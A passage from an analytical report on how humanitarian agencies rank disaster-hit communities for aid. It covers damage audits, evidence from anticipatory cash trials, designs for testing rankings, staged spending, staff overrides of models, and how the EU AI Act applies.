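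The survey falls short of a full audit. The team chose five of the municipalities because volunteers had mapped them most densely, and it used only clusters with at least 20 buildings. The results therefore can't show how accurate the grades were across the whole typhoon area, or for isolated houses. A smaller problem was that surveyors copied ten-digit building numbers by hand, and their mistakes wasted a lot of effort by making several hundred records impossible to match.

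Nepal provides better evidence on how few visits an agency needs. After the 2015 earthquake, engineers graded the damage to 751,799 buildings in 11 districts, but this census took until July 2016. In *G-DIF* (2020), Loos, Lallemant and colleagues used the census to simulate small early surveys. They drew 100 of 80,200 map squares at random, combined the damage in those squares with a forecast, shaking data and satellite data, and predicted the damage in the rest. The mean squared error was 47% lower than for a standard engineering forecast. With 50 squares, the method was more accurate than the engineering forecast in 99.7% of 1,000 simulated draws.

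The Nepal forecast had the same flaw as the model in the village example. On a damage scale of one to five, its average error was 0.06 of a grade across the whole region but 0.9 in Makawanpur district. The 100-square sample cut the Makawanpur error to 0.04. These results measure accuracy square by square, so they don't directly show how many communities would have moved in a ranking.

In a 2022 study, Loos and colleagues estimated how much survey teams could cover in a week, assuming that one surveyor can grade 20 buildings a day.

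| Earthquake | Buildings in sample | Surveyors | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti 2010 | 7,250 | 50 | 7 |
| New Zealand 2011 | 3,000 | 30 | 5 |
| Nepal 2015 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Italy 2016 | 60 | 3 | 1 |

These figures come from the researchers' field experience, not from records of real surveys, and the Nepal figure looks optimistic. The 2020 study allowed two to four weeks to survey 250 to 1,150 buildings across just 50 mountain locations. Grading even 1,150 buildings would take only 58 surveyor-days, so surveyors would presumably spend most of the time travelling.

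Suppose a surveyor needs three days for each of the 100 villages in the example, one to grade 20 random houses and two to travel. The survey then takes 300 surveyor-days, or 30 people working for ten days. At an assumed $100 per surveyor per day, including transport, it costs $30,000, less than 1% of the $4 million that CERF released for Haiti before Hurricane Melissa. Grading 20 houses per village instead of all of them widens the margin of error on the corrected mean from 2 points to about 2.5.

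### Whether the visits waste teams in an emergency

A field sample can take staff away from relief work, since a team checking an undamaged village could be handing out tents in a ruined one. An audit should therefore not use rescuers, medics or helicopters in the first days after an earthquake. Using other staff is easier to justify. The Haiyan surveyors were students, and their work ran alongside a shelter assessment so that the two could share resources.

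Whether field visits are worth their cost depends on how much aid staff can still redirect. Suppose the visits cost as much as 50 kits, and each kit averts 1 unit of suffering when distributed according to the ranking. If the visits show that data-poor villages are ranked too low, staff can redirect 200 kits to places where each averts 2 units, a gain of 200. The visits are then worthwhile if the chance of such a finding is above 25%. If only 20 kits remain, the gain can't exceed 20, so the visits can be worth their cost only if they also improve aid in the next disaster. An agency should therefore time the visits to finish before it commits its second round of aid.

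The objection also assumes that the low-ranked villages are fine, which is what the visits are meant to test. In the Haiyan survey, half of the buildings labeled "undamaged" were in fact damaged. A random visit may be the only way the agency learns about people in a village that the model ranked too low.

Surveyors who visit people in distress to collect data have obligations to them. A team that finds a wrecked village has to be able to call for help and should carry basic supplies. Giving aid after the count doesn't bias it. Surveyors should tell residents that a visit is not a promise of aid, and they can grade houses from outside without questioning bereaved families. If the road to a village is too dangerous, the agency should count the village as unreachable and widen the bounds instead of pressing the team to go.

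Staff must also be free to respond to a credible call for help from a village outside the sample. They should go at once, but use its result only for that village and rely on the random sample to estimate results for the other villages. Even if everyone is sure a village is fine, staff should keep it in the draw, because a miss there would otherwise go unnoticed.

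## Whether the aid did more good where the model sent it

A field sample can show which villages lost the most houses, but even a perfect count of losses can't show where aid did the most good, because nobody observes the same village both with and without aid. Suppose an agency has cash for only one of two villages. Its model could rank village P first and correctly predict that P will lose more houses, but the cash could still do more good in the other village.

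| Village | Houses lost | Families going hungry without cash | Families going hungry with cash | Hunger averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Q | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

The agency pays P and surveys both villages a month later. It finds 45% of families hungry in P and 40% in Q. The cash lowered hunger in P from 50% to 45%, but it would have lowered hunger in Q from 40% to 20%, four times as much. The survey can't show this, because the agency can't observe P without the cash or Q with it. Staff may wrongly conclude that P was the right choice because it is still worse off, and a critic may wrongly conclude that the cash did harm because the village that got it has more hunger.

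To estimate how people would have fared without aid, researchers compare them with similar people who got none or got it later. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have fared alike without aid. Funded and unfunded villages usually don't meet this condition, because funding went to the villages ranked as worse off.

### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

In July 2020, WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to each of 23,434 very poor households along the Jamuna River, enough for about two weeks of food. The cash arrived an average of seven days before the local flood peak. In 2019, similar aid had come about 100 days after the peak. The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society also paid 4,500 taka to each of 3,789 households in July 2020, according to Gros.

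WFP had no time to set up a randomised trial. It paid through one mobile-money company, bKash, and dropped households on its list that had no working bKash account. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) uses those dropped households as a comparison group. The researchers phoned 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had dropped, 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. The first row of the table comes from a smaller survey two months later.

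| Outcome | Without cash | Change with cash |
|---|---|---|
| Went a full day without eating during the flood | 29% of households | 62% lower |
| Children ate three meals the day before the survey | 80% of households | 5% higher |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 19% higher |
| Livestock that died in two months | 0.62 per household | 10% lower |
| Area of crops lost | About 630 square metres | 10% lower (weak evidence) |
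| Kinds of household assets lost or damaged, out of 15 | 1.3 | No clear change |
| Amount borrowed, among borrowers | 8,596 taka | No clear change |

The two groups were alike in most respects, but households selected for payment had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no survey from before the flood. Some of the difference in outcomes could therefore come from whatever makes a family keep its account active. Among respondents with no schooling, the welfare results held, but the results for asset losses and preparations became too uncertain to rely on. The large fall in days without food is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it relies on what people remembered five months later.

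The cash affected what people ate far more than what they lost. Nine in ten households that received it spent some on food or water. It also helped some families move their animals, which 21% of recipients did, compared with 17% of other households. But two weeks' food money can't stop wind from tearing off a roof. Roof-strengthening kits might, but most aid affects hunger, debt and illness more than the building damage that models predict.

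Aid can also prevent deaths, through evacuation or clean water, but a survey of this size can't measure that. The floods killed 257 of the more than 5.5 million people affected. That rate implies about two deaths among the roughly 43,000 people in the surveyed households, so the survey could not have detected an effect even if aid had prevented every death.

### When a success looks like a false alarm

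If early aid prevents the harm that a model predicted, a correct forecast can look wrong. In the Bangladesh survey, 29% of households that received no payment went a day without food, and the results imply that about 11% of paid households did. Suppose an agency counts a village as hit if at least 20% of its households went a day without food. With these rates, a paid village and an unpaid village with identical floods would be classified differently, and the forecast for the paid village would count as a false alarm.

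Retraining the model on the 11% hunger rate makes this worse, because the model will treat the paid village as one that copes well and rank it lower next time. The village then gets no cash, and hunger returns to 29%.

The distortion depends on how much aid changes the outcome. Aid cut livestock deaths by only about a tenth, so a village that would have lost 30% of its animals would lose 27%, which barely affects the forecast's score. Scores for hunger and human deaths are more easily distorted, and these are usually the outcomes the agency cares about most.

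The agency should therefore check the forecast and the aid separately. It can test the forecast against water levels, flooded area or roof damage, which cash hardly affects. It can test the aid by comparing hunger or debt in similar groups that did and didn't receive it. To train a model to predict hunger, analysts need data from some unaided households in high-risk places, which the agency won't have if it pays everyone at the top of its list.

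Agencies can also exploit this problem by claiming that every false alarm was a disaster they prevented. Evaluators can settle many of these claims with river gauge readings, because cash aid doesn't change the water level. If the river never rose, the forecast was wrong, even if the payment did some good.

Gaus, Steets and Kröner (2026), in *Evaluation of GFFO funding on Anticipatory Action („Vorausschauende humanitäre Hilfe“)*, report that aid funded by the German foreign office added value even when the disaster struck somewhere other than forecast. They base this on case studies in three countries and a survey. The survey results may be too favourable, because all 38 people who rated effectiveness had received that funding. If aid also helps in the wrong places, finding that it helped is not evidence that the model chose the right ones.

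### Early cash compared with later cash

Later trials tested whether cash does more good early than late. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned villages to get the same sum either around the flood peak or at least a month later. The food score in the table, which averaged about 47, measures how often a household eats different kinds of food. The coping score rises when families skip meals or borrow food.

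| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
| Households in first survey | 2,212 | 4,721 |
| Cash per household | $115 | $41 |
| Early payments began | 2 days after the peak | 2 days before the peak |
| Later payments | 1.5 months after the peak | 1 month after the peak |
| Food score before the later group was paid | 2.9 points higher | No clear difference |
| Coping score before the later group was paid | 1.0 point lower | 1.3 points lower |
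| Food score after both groups were paid | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In the first survey, life satisfaction across the two countries was 0.18 standard deviations higher in the early group than in the later group. In Bangladesh, the early group had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more. Most of these differences disappeared after the later group received its money.

The groups could have become equal because both were benefiting or because the effect of the early cash had worn off. A third group in Bangladesh, which waited two months for its money, helps distinguish these explanations. About six weeks after the early payments, the early group's food score was still 2.25 points higher than that of the group waiting for its money, so the benefit had lasted. According to a WFP brief, the early advantage lasted up to six weeks in Nepal and up to eight weeks to three months in Bangladesh,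 depending on the outcome.

Christian and colleagues call this an overall gain, because the early group did better at first and no worse later. In *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?*, a review for the charity Mercy Corps, Humphrey and Kurtz (2026) allow that reading but warn that the total gain may be "modest at best". The two views are compatible, because a family that eats better for a month is better off even if nobody can detect the difference by the next planting season.

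Results elsewhere were different. In north-east Nigeria, $400 given before severe flooding did not clearly improve food consumption compared with aid given afterwards, but it let families reinforce shelters and protect what they owned. In Mongolia, $236 given before an extreme winter helped poorer herders avoid large losses of livestock. In Niger, cash given before a drought improved food security more than the usual response did, but livelihoods did not differ. In Somalia, a single payment of $210 reduced livestock losses, but three payments of $70 did not clearly do so.

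The Somali result shows that the benefit of aid depends on its form as well as where it goes, so a herding district might deserve to rank first for a lump sum but not for monthly payments.

None of these trials tested whether the model had chosen the right places. In Nepal, researchers drew lots only among villages already forecast to flood, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Impact Evaluation of the Pilot Forecast-based Financing in Nepal*. Christian and colleagues say their experiment does not assess targeting, because they selected both groups before the flood. In practice, an agency that waits can see which places flooded, so worse targeting may offset some of the advantage of early cash.

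### What the reviews leave untested

WFP (2025) reviewed 16 studies of its early aid in 12 countries. Sorted by what they compared, they come out as follows.

| Comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Early aid with no early aid | 13 |
| Early aid with the same aid later | 2 |
| No comparison group | 1 |
| One ranking of places with another | 0 |

The review's two studies of timing are the Nepal and Bangladesh trials, and one of its 13 studies is an earlier version of Pople and colleagues' work. Because of this overlap, the review doesn't independently confirm the evidence above.

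On average, early aid raised the share of households with an acceptable food score by 7%. The results ranged from an 18% rise in part of Mozambique to a 1.7% fall in Zimbabwe, even though aided farmers there harvested far more than the others. There was no clear benefit in Haiti. Most of the studies either found no statistically clear effect on this measure or didn't test for one.

WFP argues that the overall pattern is still convincing because the comparison group started out better off in some studies and worse off in others, so the same bias can't explain all the results. This is a reasonable argument that early aid has some benefit, but it gives less support to the 7% figure and none to any particular ranking.

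Start Network's *Anticipatory Action in Humanitarian Interventions* (2025), a review by a network of aid charities, also found better access to food and less use of harmful coping strategies. But none of the studies it reviewed followed households for more than six months, according to Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action*, which summarises both reviews. The summary also reports that early aid often returned 1.5 to 2 times as much as aid after a disaster, though the studies calculated this inconsistently.

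Nowak describes research on targeting as mostly about error rates, which measure whether a method finds poor people but not what the aid then does for them. Humphrey and Kurtz, in *Beyond ‘Does it work?’*, list targeting among the design choices that evaluations of early aid should test next.

### When the poorest gain less

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) tested the common assumption that the worst off gain most from aid. It used data on 4,749 eligible households from a charity's cash programme in rural Kenya. The programme wasn't disaster aid, but it had randomly varied when households got the cash.

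They used a generalized random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and can be used to look for differences in how much people gain. From facts known before the programme, such as household size, it predicted how much each household would consume without the cash and how much the cash would add. The researchers then picked out the most deprived half of the households and, separately, the half that would gain most, so a household could be in both.

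The most deprived half of households consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most. But the cash raised consumption 64% more in the half that gained most than in the most deprived half. Households headed by middle-aged adults were more likely to gain a lot, while those headed by young or old people were more likely to be deprived. People who had recently applied for a loan also tended to gain more, perhaps because the cash paid for investments they couldn't otherwise afford.

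If a unit of consumption counts the same for everyone, the half that gains most therefore comes first. The most deprived come first only if a unit counts more than 1.64 times as much for them.

Averages hide differences between households, so the researchers also looked for the list of recipients that would maximise

Σₕ Σₜ W(Y⁰ₕₜ + Tₕ × Δₕₜ)

Here Y⁰ₕₜ is what household h would consume at time t without cash, and Δₕₜ is what the cash adds. Tₕ is 1 if the household gets cash and 0 if it doesn't. W converts consumption into social value. If W is a straight line, every unit of consumption counts equally. The more W flattens at higher consumption, the more priority the poor get.

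Across the range of curves economists usually assume, the best list included at least as many of the households that gained most as it did of the most deprived households. In the published version, Haushofer and colleagues (2025) conclude that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

Food security was an exception, because the more deprived households seemed to gain more on an index of going without food. The researchers suspect that the index measures food per person, which makes gains look small in large families that got the same sum as small ones. When they used total food consumption instead, the two aims conflicted again. That correction is fair, since a gain of 2 units for each of eight people adds up to more than a gain of 5 for each of two.

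The Kenyan result is good evidence that the people who need aid most can differ from those who gain most from it, but it doesn't show that a relief agency should pass over the poorest after a flood. A family with no food may gain most from cash that week, even if a family with a shop would gain more over two years. Haushofer and colleagues also cite a cash programme in Niger where researchers found no conflict between reaching the neediest and reaching those who would gain most.

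Predicting benefit is difficult too. In Kenya, households selected using ordinary regression gained much less than predicted. *Cash versus Kind* (2021), a trial in Rwanda comparing cash with a nutrition programme, found that the people who did better with cash differed from one outcome to another, so choosing recipients by expected benefit brought only modest gains on broad measures of welfare. In Kenya, by contrast, the same households tended to gain in consumption, assets and income. An agency that replaces a damage model with a benefit model has to test the new model too.

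### Designs that test the ranking itself

Suppose an agency can fund 100 of 1,000 villages. It funds the top 60 outright and draws lots for 20 places among the next 40. A month or two later, it surveys all 40. If the share of hungry families varies between villages with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimated effect of aid has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points.

This draw measures what aid does near the cut-off, but not whether aid would do more good further down the ranking. To find out, the agency can use its other 20 places for a second draw among the 40 villages ranked 281 to 320. If aid prevents clearly more hunger there than near the cut-off, the ranking has the two groups in the wrong order. The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so this comparison can detect only a large mistake.

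If the agency has already funded villages strictly by score, analysts can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. They fit a line relating hunger to the score on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. If estimated hunger there is 22% on the funded side and 34% on the unfunded side, the aid lowered hunger by about 12 percentage points.

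This method doesn't withhold aid for a test, but it needs more villages than a lottery, and its results apply only to villages near the line. It also fails if staff push favoured villages over the line. If staff also weigh road access or local capacity, as the Philippine Red Cross does, there may be no clear jump to measure.

The most direct test is to randomly assign whole districts to one of two rankings. Suppose there are 40 districts, each with 100 villages and enough money to aid 20. In each district, the rankings agree on 15 villages and differ on the other five. Aid averts 10 points of hunger in the villages that only ranking A picks and 6 points in those that only ranking B picks.

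Averaged over all 100 villages, the two rankings differ by 0.2 points, too small a difference for any realistic survey to detect. If the agency surveys only the ten disputed villages in each district, the difference rises to 2 points. With the same spread of 10 points between villages, the margin is also about 2 points, so even a trial in 40 districts would identify the better ranking only about half the time. Staff should therefore count the disputed villages before they plan such a trial. They can also draw lots among the disputed villages within each district, so that differences between districts don't make the result less precise.

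| Design | Earliest answer on hunger | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Draw among near-ties | 1 to 3 months after the aid | Surveying funded and unfunded villages |
| Comparison at the cut-off | 1 to 3 months, or at once if surveys exist | Finding enough villages near the line |
| Two rankings in different districts | Often several years | Waiting for enough disasters |

If a typical flood hits eight districts and comes once a year, it takes five years to reach 40 districts. Publication adds more time. The Nepal trial studied a flood in October 2022 and finished its surveys in May 2023, but its paper came out in November 2025. An agency that wants to use the results in the next season has to analyse them itself.

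### When early results can stand in for later welfare

Agencies will usually have to judge a ranking by surveys taken within weeks. If the aim is to prevent hunger during a flood, a survey of hunger in those weeks measures the outcome directly, and no later survey is needed. If the aim includes how families live a year later, an early measure can substitute for a later one only if aid affects later welfare mainly through what the early survey measures, and the relationship between that measure and later welfare is the same in the places being compared.

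Whether aid appears to have helped can depend on what a survey measures and when. In Nigeria, a survey of food alone would have missed the reinforced shelters and protected assets. In Bangladesh in 2020, more children in paid households were eating three meals a day after three months, but not after five. Adults' diets showed no clear gain at three months and a large one at five. The second survey was much smaller and left out some of the worst-hit areas, which may partly explain these changes. Even so, an agency could reach opposite conclusions depending on whose meals it counted and when.

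The survey's timing also has to suit the aid. WFP warns that if cash is meant to last 30 days, a food survey six weeks after payment may come too late to find an effect.

Animals, tools and expensive debt are better early signs of later welfare than one week's meals, because families carry them into the next season. An agency can check how well these early signs predict later welfare by following a random subset of households for a year, then use the results in the next disaster. Until then, it should be careful about comparing herders with day labourers on one early measure, since a saved cow and a week of good meals affect the following year differently.

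How long the benefit lasts can also change which of two places appears to have gained more from aid. Suppose aid lowers hunger in one village by 10 percentage points for six weeks and in another by 3 points for 30 weeks. A survey in week four would show a much larger benefit in the first village. But multiplying each reduction by the number of weeks it lasts gives 60 for the first village and 90 for the second, so the aid prevented more hunger in the second.

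## Allocating aid while the ranking is unproven

An agency has to act on a ranking before most of the evidence about it arrives. Until then, the agency can spend in ways that limit the harm from a wrong ranking and show whether the ranking was wrong. The five rules below do this, with some drawbacks: releasing money in stages, keeping a reserve, protecting places with poor data, drawing lots among near-ties, and letting people appeal.

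### Spending 70 now and 30 in two weeks

Suppose an agency has a budget of 100, and each unit it spends today, using the model's ranking, averts 1 unit of suffering. If it spends everything at once, it averts 100. Alternatively, it can spend 70 today and hold 30 until the rapid assessment report arrives in two weeks. The report helps staff choose better places, which raises the good that each held unit does by a share g. But late aid loses a share d of its value. The total is then

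70 + 30 × (1 + g) × (1 − d)

| Gain from new facts (g) | 10% of value lost by waiting | 25% lost | 50% lost | Waiting stops paying when the loss reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7 | 94.8 | 86.5 | 9% |
| 25% | 103.8 | 98.1 | 88.8 | 20% |
| 50% | 110.5 | 103.8 | 92.5 | 33% |
| 100% | 124.0 | 115.0 | 100.0 | 50% |

Waiting for new facts does more good than allocating aid now only if d, the share of the aid's benefit lost to delay, is below g ÷ (1 + g), where g is the proportional increase in benefit from a better ranking. If the new facts would change the order of only a few communities, almost any delay does more harm than good.

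How much people lose by waiting depends on the kind of aid. A roof-strengthening kit is useless once the storm has passed, so no improvement in the ranking could justify holding it back. Cash keeps more of its value. In the Nepal and Bangladesh trials, families who got their money a month or more later had a harder time while they waited, but most of the differences disappeared once the money came. An agency could therefore send kits and clean water at once and hold back part of the cash while it checks the ranking.

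The report may also be late. Suppose it has only an even chance of arriving by day 14, and that otherwise staff spend the 30 using the old ranking. With a gain of 50% and a loss of 25%, the expected total falls from 103.8 to 98.1, so the agency should not wait. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a timely report is above two-thirds.

The gain from holding back money differs from place to place, because new facts seldom push the top places off the list but often change which places belong near the cut-off. The formula leaves out this difference, so taken literally it implies that whenever holding back 30 is worthwhile, holding back all 100 is even better. The agency should instead start by funding the places that would stay on the list under any plausible correction, and hold back only the money for the rest. Staff can estimate the gain by ranking the communities in past disasters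 twice, once with the facts known on the first day and once with those known two weeks later.

UNDP's RAPIDA already starts with an early assessment and then refines it with field evidence, as Qehaja describes, so money released in stages could follow the same timetable.

### A reserve for places found late

Staged money goes out on a fixed date, while a reserve stays unassigned until someone finds a badly hit place that the ranking missed. Holding a reserve means that people who could have had help now must wait, even though no such place may ever be found.

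How many kits an agency should hold back depends on how likely late-found villages are to need them. Suppose a kit averts 1 unit of suffering if staff send it today, 3 units if it goes to a wrecked village found in the third week, and 0.6 units if no such village is found and it goes to the next place on the list. If p is the chance that a late-found village will need the kit, holding it is better when 3p + 0.6(1 − p) > 1, which means p is above about 17%. If late-found villages needed at least 100 kits in three of the last ten floods and at least 150 in one, the agency should hold 100 kits but not 150.

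The reserve needs a closing date, or the money may go unspent for months. It also does little good unless someone is looking for places the ranking missed, so it works best alongside an audit sample.

### Places with poor data

An agency can protect poorly recorded places by ranking every place on an upper estimate of harm instead of on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that one village lost 30% of its houses, give or take 4 points, and that another with few records lost 24%, give or take 15. The second village then ranks first because its upper estimate is 39%, compared with 34% for the first village.

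If the predictions are right on average, giving places a bonus for uncertainty sends aid to those that lost less, because uncertainty alone doesn't make a village worse off. The bonus makes sense if aid workers record what they find, because the agency then learns about places it knows little about. It also makes sense if predictions for such places tend to be too low, but correcting the predictions is better, and doing both counts the same problem twice. The bonus could also encourage districts to file fewer reports in order to move up the list.

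A minimum share for data-poor villages is cruder and easier to explain. Suppose the model would fund 100 villages, ten of them data-poor, and the agency requires at least 25 to be data-poor. Fifteen data-poor villages then replace fifteen with better records. If aid would avert 1 unit of suffering in each village that loses its place and 0.8 in each replacement, the rule averts 3 fewer units out of about 100. If aid would avert 1.5 units in each replacement, the rule averts 7.5 more. Most agencies should probably choose the minimum share, because they can work out the likely loss beforehand and the rule doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

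### Near-ties and appeals

Drawing lots is fair when claims are nearly equal, and it gives the agency similar funded and unfunded places to compare. A draw sacrifices little if the places really would benefit about equally. Suppose 40 villages are within the model's margin of error and there is money for 20. The benefit of aid falls steadily from 1.05 units in the first village to 0.95 in the last. Funding the first 20 yields 20.5 units and a draw yields 20 on average, so the draw loses about 2% of the benefit even if the model's order is exactly right. Explaining to a village why it lost is the greater difficulty, which is a reason to publish the list and hold the draw in public.

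Appeals let communities and local staff report harm that the model missed, and checking them can cost less than finding it through random visits. In the earlier audit example, each visit cost about $300, and random visits to 45 low-ranked villages found four with severe damage, or about $3,375 per severely damaged village found. If one appeal in four is correct, checking appeals at the same cost per visit would bring that down to about $1,200.

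But people have to be able to appeal. *Principled and Accountable Use of Information and Communication Technologies in Humanitarian Action*, a page from GDPC, a Red Cross disaster preparedness centre, estimates that the Red Cross movement has more than 200,000 local branches, and many of the most remote have little or no reliable connection. Most calls to an appeals line would come from places with a phone signal and a mayor confident enough to complain. The agency should therefore keep visiting some communities at random, and should never treat silence as a sign that a village is fine. WFP's tool NEMO uses AI to help collect feedback and complaints from hotlines and monitor their quality. Staff need to check tools like this too, including how they handle minority languages.

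### Whether staff should override the model

In 2022 the UN system adopted AI principles that require people to be able to overrule an AI system and bar organisations from leaving life-or-death decisions to AI. WFP adopted the principles soon afterwards. How freely staff should overrule the system is still disputed.

Wide discretion can help because people on the ground know things the data don't contain. FAO carried out part of its plan before Typhoon Man-yi even though OCHA's forecast had missed its deadline. Someone free to act on the rain forecast might have sent help before Typhoon Kalmaegi, whose winds were too weak to meet the Red Cross's trigger. A 2026 study by CARE International warns that donors who insist on scientifically validated triggers may exclude what communities know.

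Discretion can, however, bring back favouritism, because a minister can find reasons to send aid to their home province. CARE International found that national authorities sometimes declined to validate an activation when the forecast conflicted with government data. The study doesn't establish whether the forecasts or the government data were more accurate. Human judgement can also go wrong without favouritism. The committees that classify hunger appear to undercount it, and the community meetings in Bangladesh found far fewer of the poorest households, as measured by consumption, than a proxy means test did.

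None of these cases includes a comparison between a model's ranking of communities and the same ranking after staff changed it, so the dispute remains open. A sensible compromise is to let staff add communities to the aid list, using the reserve, but not remove them. A well-connected village might still be added when it shouldn't be, but no other village would lose its aid. Aid would still go to communities that staff correctly believe are unharmed, so the agency might allow removals after a visit.

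Staff should write down each override and the reason for it before they know the outcome. Inspectors can then visit both the village that staff added and the next village on the model's list. If the staff's village is the worse hit in at least 28 of 40 pairs, that would justify giving staff more freedom to override the model, because the chance of such a result would be less than 1% if they had no special insight.

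### What to write down before the disaster

An agency that defines success only after a disaster can nearly always find a measure on which its model did well. For example, the Red Cross's activation for Typhoon Fung-wong was a hit if judged by wind speed but a false alarm if judged by the number of houses destroyed. The agency should publish five things before the season starts, shown here with entries for an invented flood model.

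| Commitment | Example |
|---|---|
| Welfare target | Fewest days without food in the first two months, with a day counting double for the poorest fifth |
| Label | Share of houses destroyed, from the district damage register |
| Known gaps | No entries from 31 mountain villages since 2019; the register counts houses, not tenant families |
| Evidence that would stop use | Audit finds under half of severely hit villages on the funded list, or damage in data-poor villages at least 5 points further above the prediction than elsewhere |
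| Later check | Day 60, by people who didn't build the model, with results published by day 90 |

The entry on stopping also needs a minimum sample size, because results from a handful of visits could cross either threshold by chance. It should name a replacement for the model, such as forecast wind multiplied by population. Otherwise staff may keep using a failed model because they have nothing else.

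Money for the later check should be set aside when the model is built, or there may be none left when the check is due. In a small survey of 24 people about 31 early-action schemes, CARE International found that 12 of 15 activations came within a year of the scheme's completion. It blames funding that pays for building schemes but seldom for maintaining them.

### What the agencies publish

OCHA comes closest to covering this list. Its peer review of the typhoon model made the label and several weaknesses public, and the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data keeps a catalogue of predictive models and released a report on a conflict-warning model in September 2024. Statements of what evidence would end a model's use are harder to find. The pilot was already running when the typhoon model's reviewers had to ask 510 how large an error would be acceptable.

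The Red Cross publishes the thresholds of its Philippine triggers, so outsiders can check whether a storm met them. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's more general draft resolution, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), would commit its members to consulting affected people and building ways for them to give feedback. It encourages members to share lessons, particularly when technology fails, but doesn't require anyone to publish a model's target, label or error rates. The resolution is on the Movement's *Draft provisional agenda* (2026) for a meeting in Geneva on 3 and 4 December. In a 2026 background paper, the Movement acknowledges that existing standards "are not always effectively applied to technology initiatives".

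WFP's AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 describes most of what a good check would need, including independent validation before use, regular audits and stress tests. But it discloses that the framework "has not yet been established" and that the validation teams are not in place. It also lists SKAI and DEEP, which map building damage, among the tools WFP already has. WFP may have staffed those teams since, but outsiders can't easily tell, because another WFP paper marks the agency's 2025 interim AI guidance "internal only". Meanwhile, *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (Steinberg, 2026) reports that WFP's hunger-tracking platform, HungerMap Live, is helping the agency decide where in Somalia to position resources.

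Many other organisations have no formal AI policy. In a January 2026 survey with 1,729 responses, about 23% reported having one (Humanitarian Leadership Academy, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted its policy in 2024, and its adviser Devidal writes in *Trying to square the circle* (2024) that the sector is still struggling to find effective safeguards.

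### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most relevant legal duties, but they don't apply yet. Annex III of the Act lists uses that generally count as high-risk. For these, providers will have to look for gaps and likely biases in their training data and design the system so that people can oversee it. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that some systems already on the market have longer, but that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

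Point 5(a), one of two entries in the annex that are relevant to disaster aid, covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. It would probably cover a system that a regional government in Spain used to score households for flood relief. It is less clear whether it would cover a system that ranked villages. The entry refers to individual people, but a village's rank may decide whether anyone there gets help.

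Point 5(d) covers the sorting of emergency calls and the dispatch or prioritisation of first response services, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) treat as a separate category. A model that decides which towns get rescue teams first fits this description well, but one that decides where cash goes three weeks later doesn't obviously fit. According to Addleshaw Goddard, having a person approve the list doesn't change the classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

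Humanitarian bodies have no general exemption from the Act. It exempts international organisations only when they use AI in cooperation with the EU or its members on law enforcement and justice, and protect people's rights adequately (Algolia, *Article 2*). This wording is narrower than the summary in Browne Jacobson's *Step 2* (2024), which lists "international cooperation" as if it were a separate ground and so might seem to include aid.

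Where an organisation is based and where people use its results matter more. According to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act guide*, the Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI, and those outside the EU if they intend the output for use there. The Netherlands Red Cross therefore can't assume that its typhoon model falls outside the Act just because the houses are in the Philippines, although ranking municipalities for roof kits may not be a listed use. A UN agency outside the EU that ranks Philippine towns has a stronger case that the Act doesn't apply. UN bodies also have immunity from legal process under a 1946 convention, so a regulator would struggle to enforce the Act against them.

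Elsewhere, the law most likely to apply to aid agencies is data protection law. GDPC counts more than 150 countries that have passed such laws or are passing them, and describes data protection as the main way to hold aid organisations to account for their technology. These laws can stop an agency from misusing a family's phone records, but they don't help families the agency has no records of.
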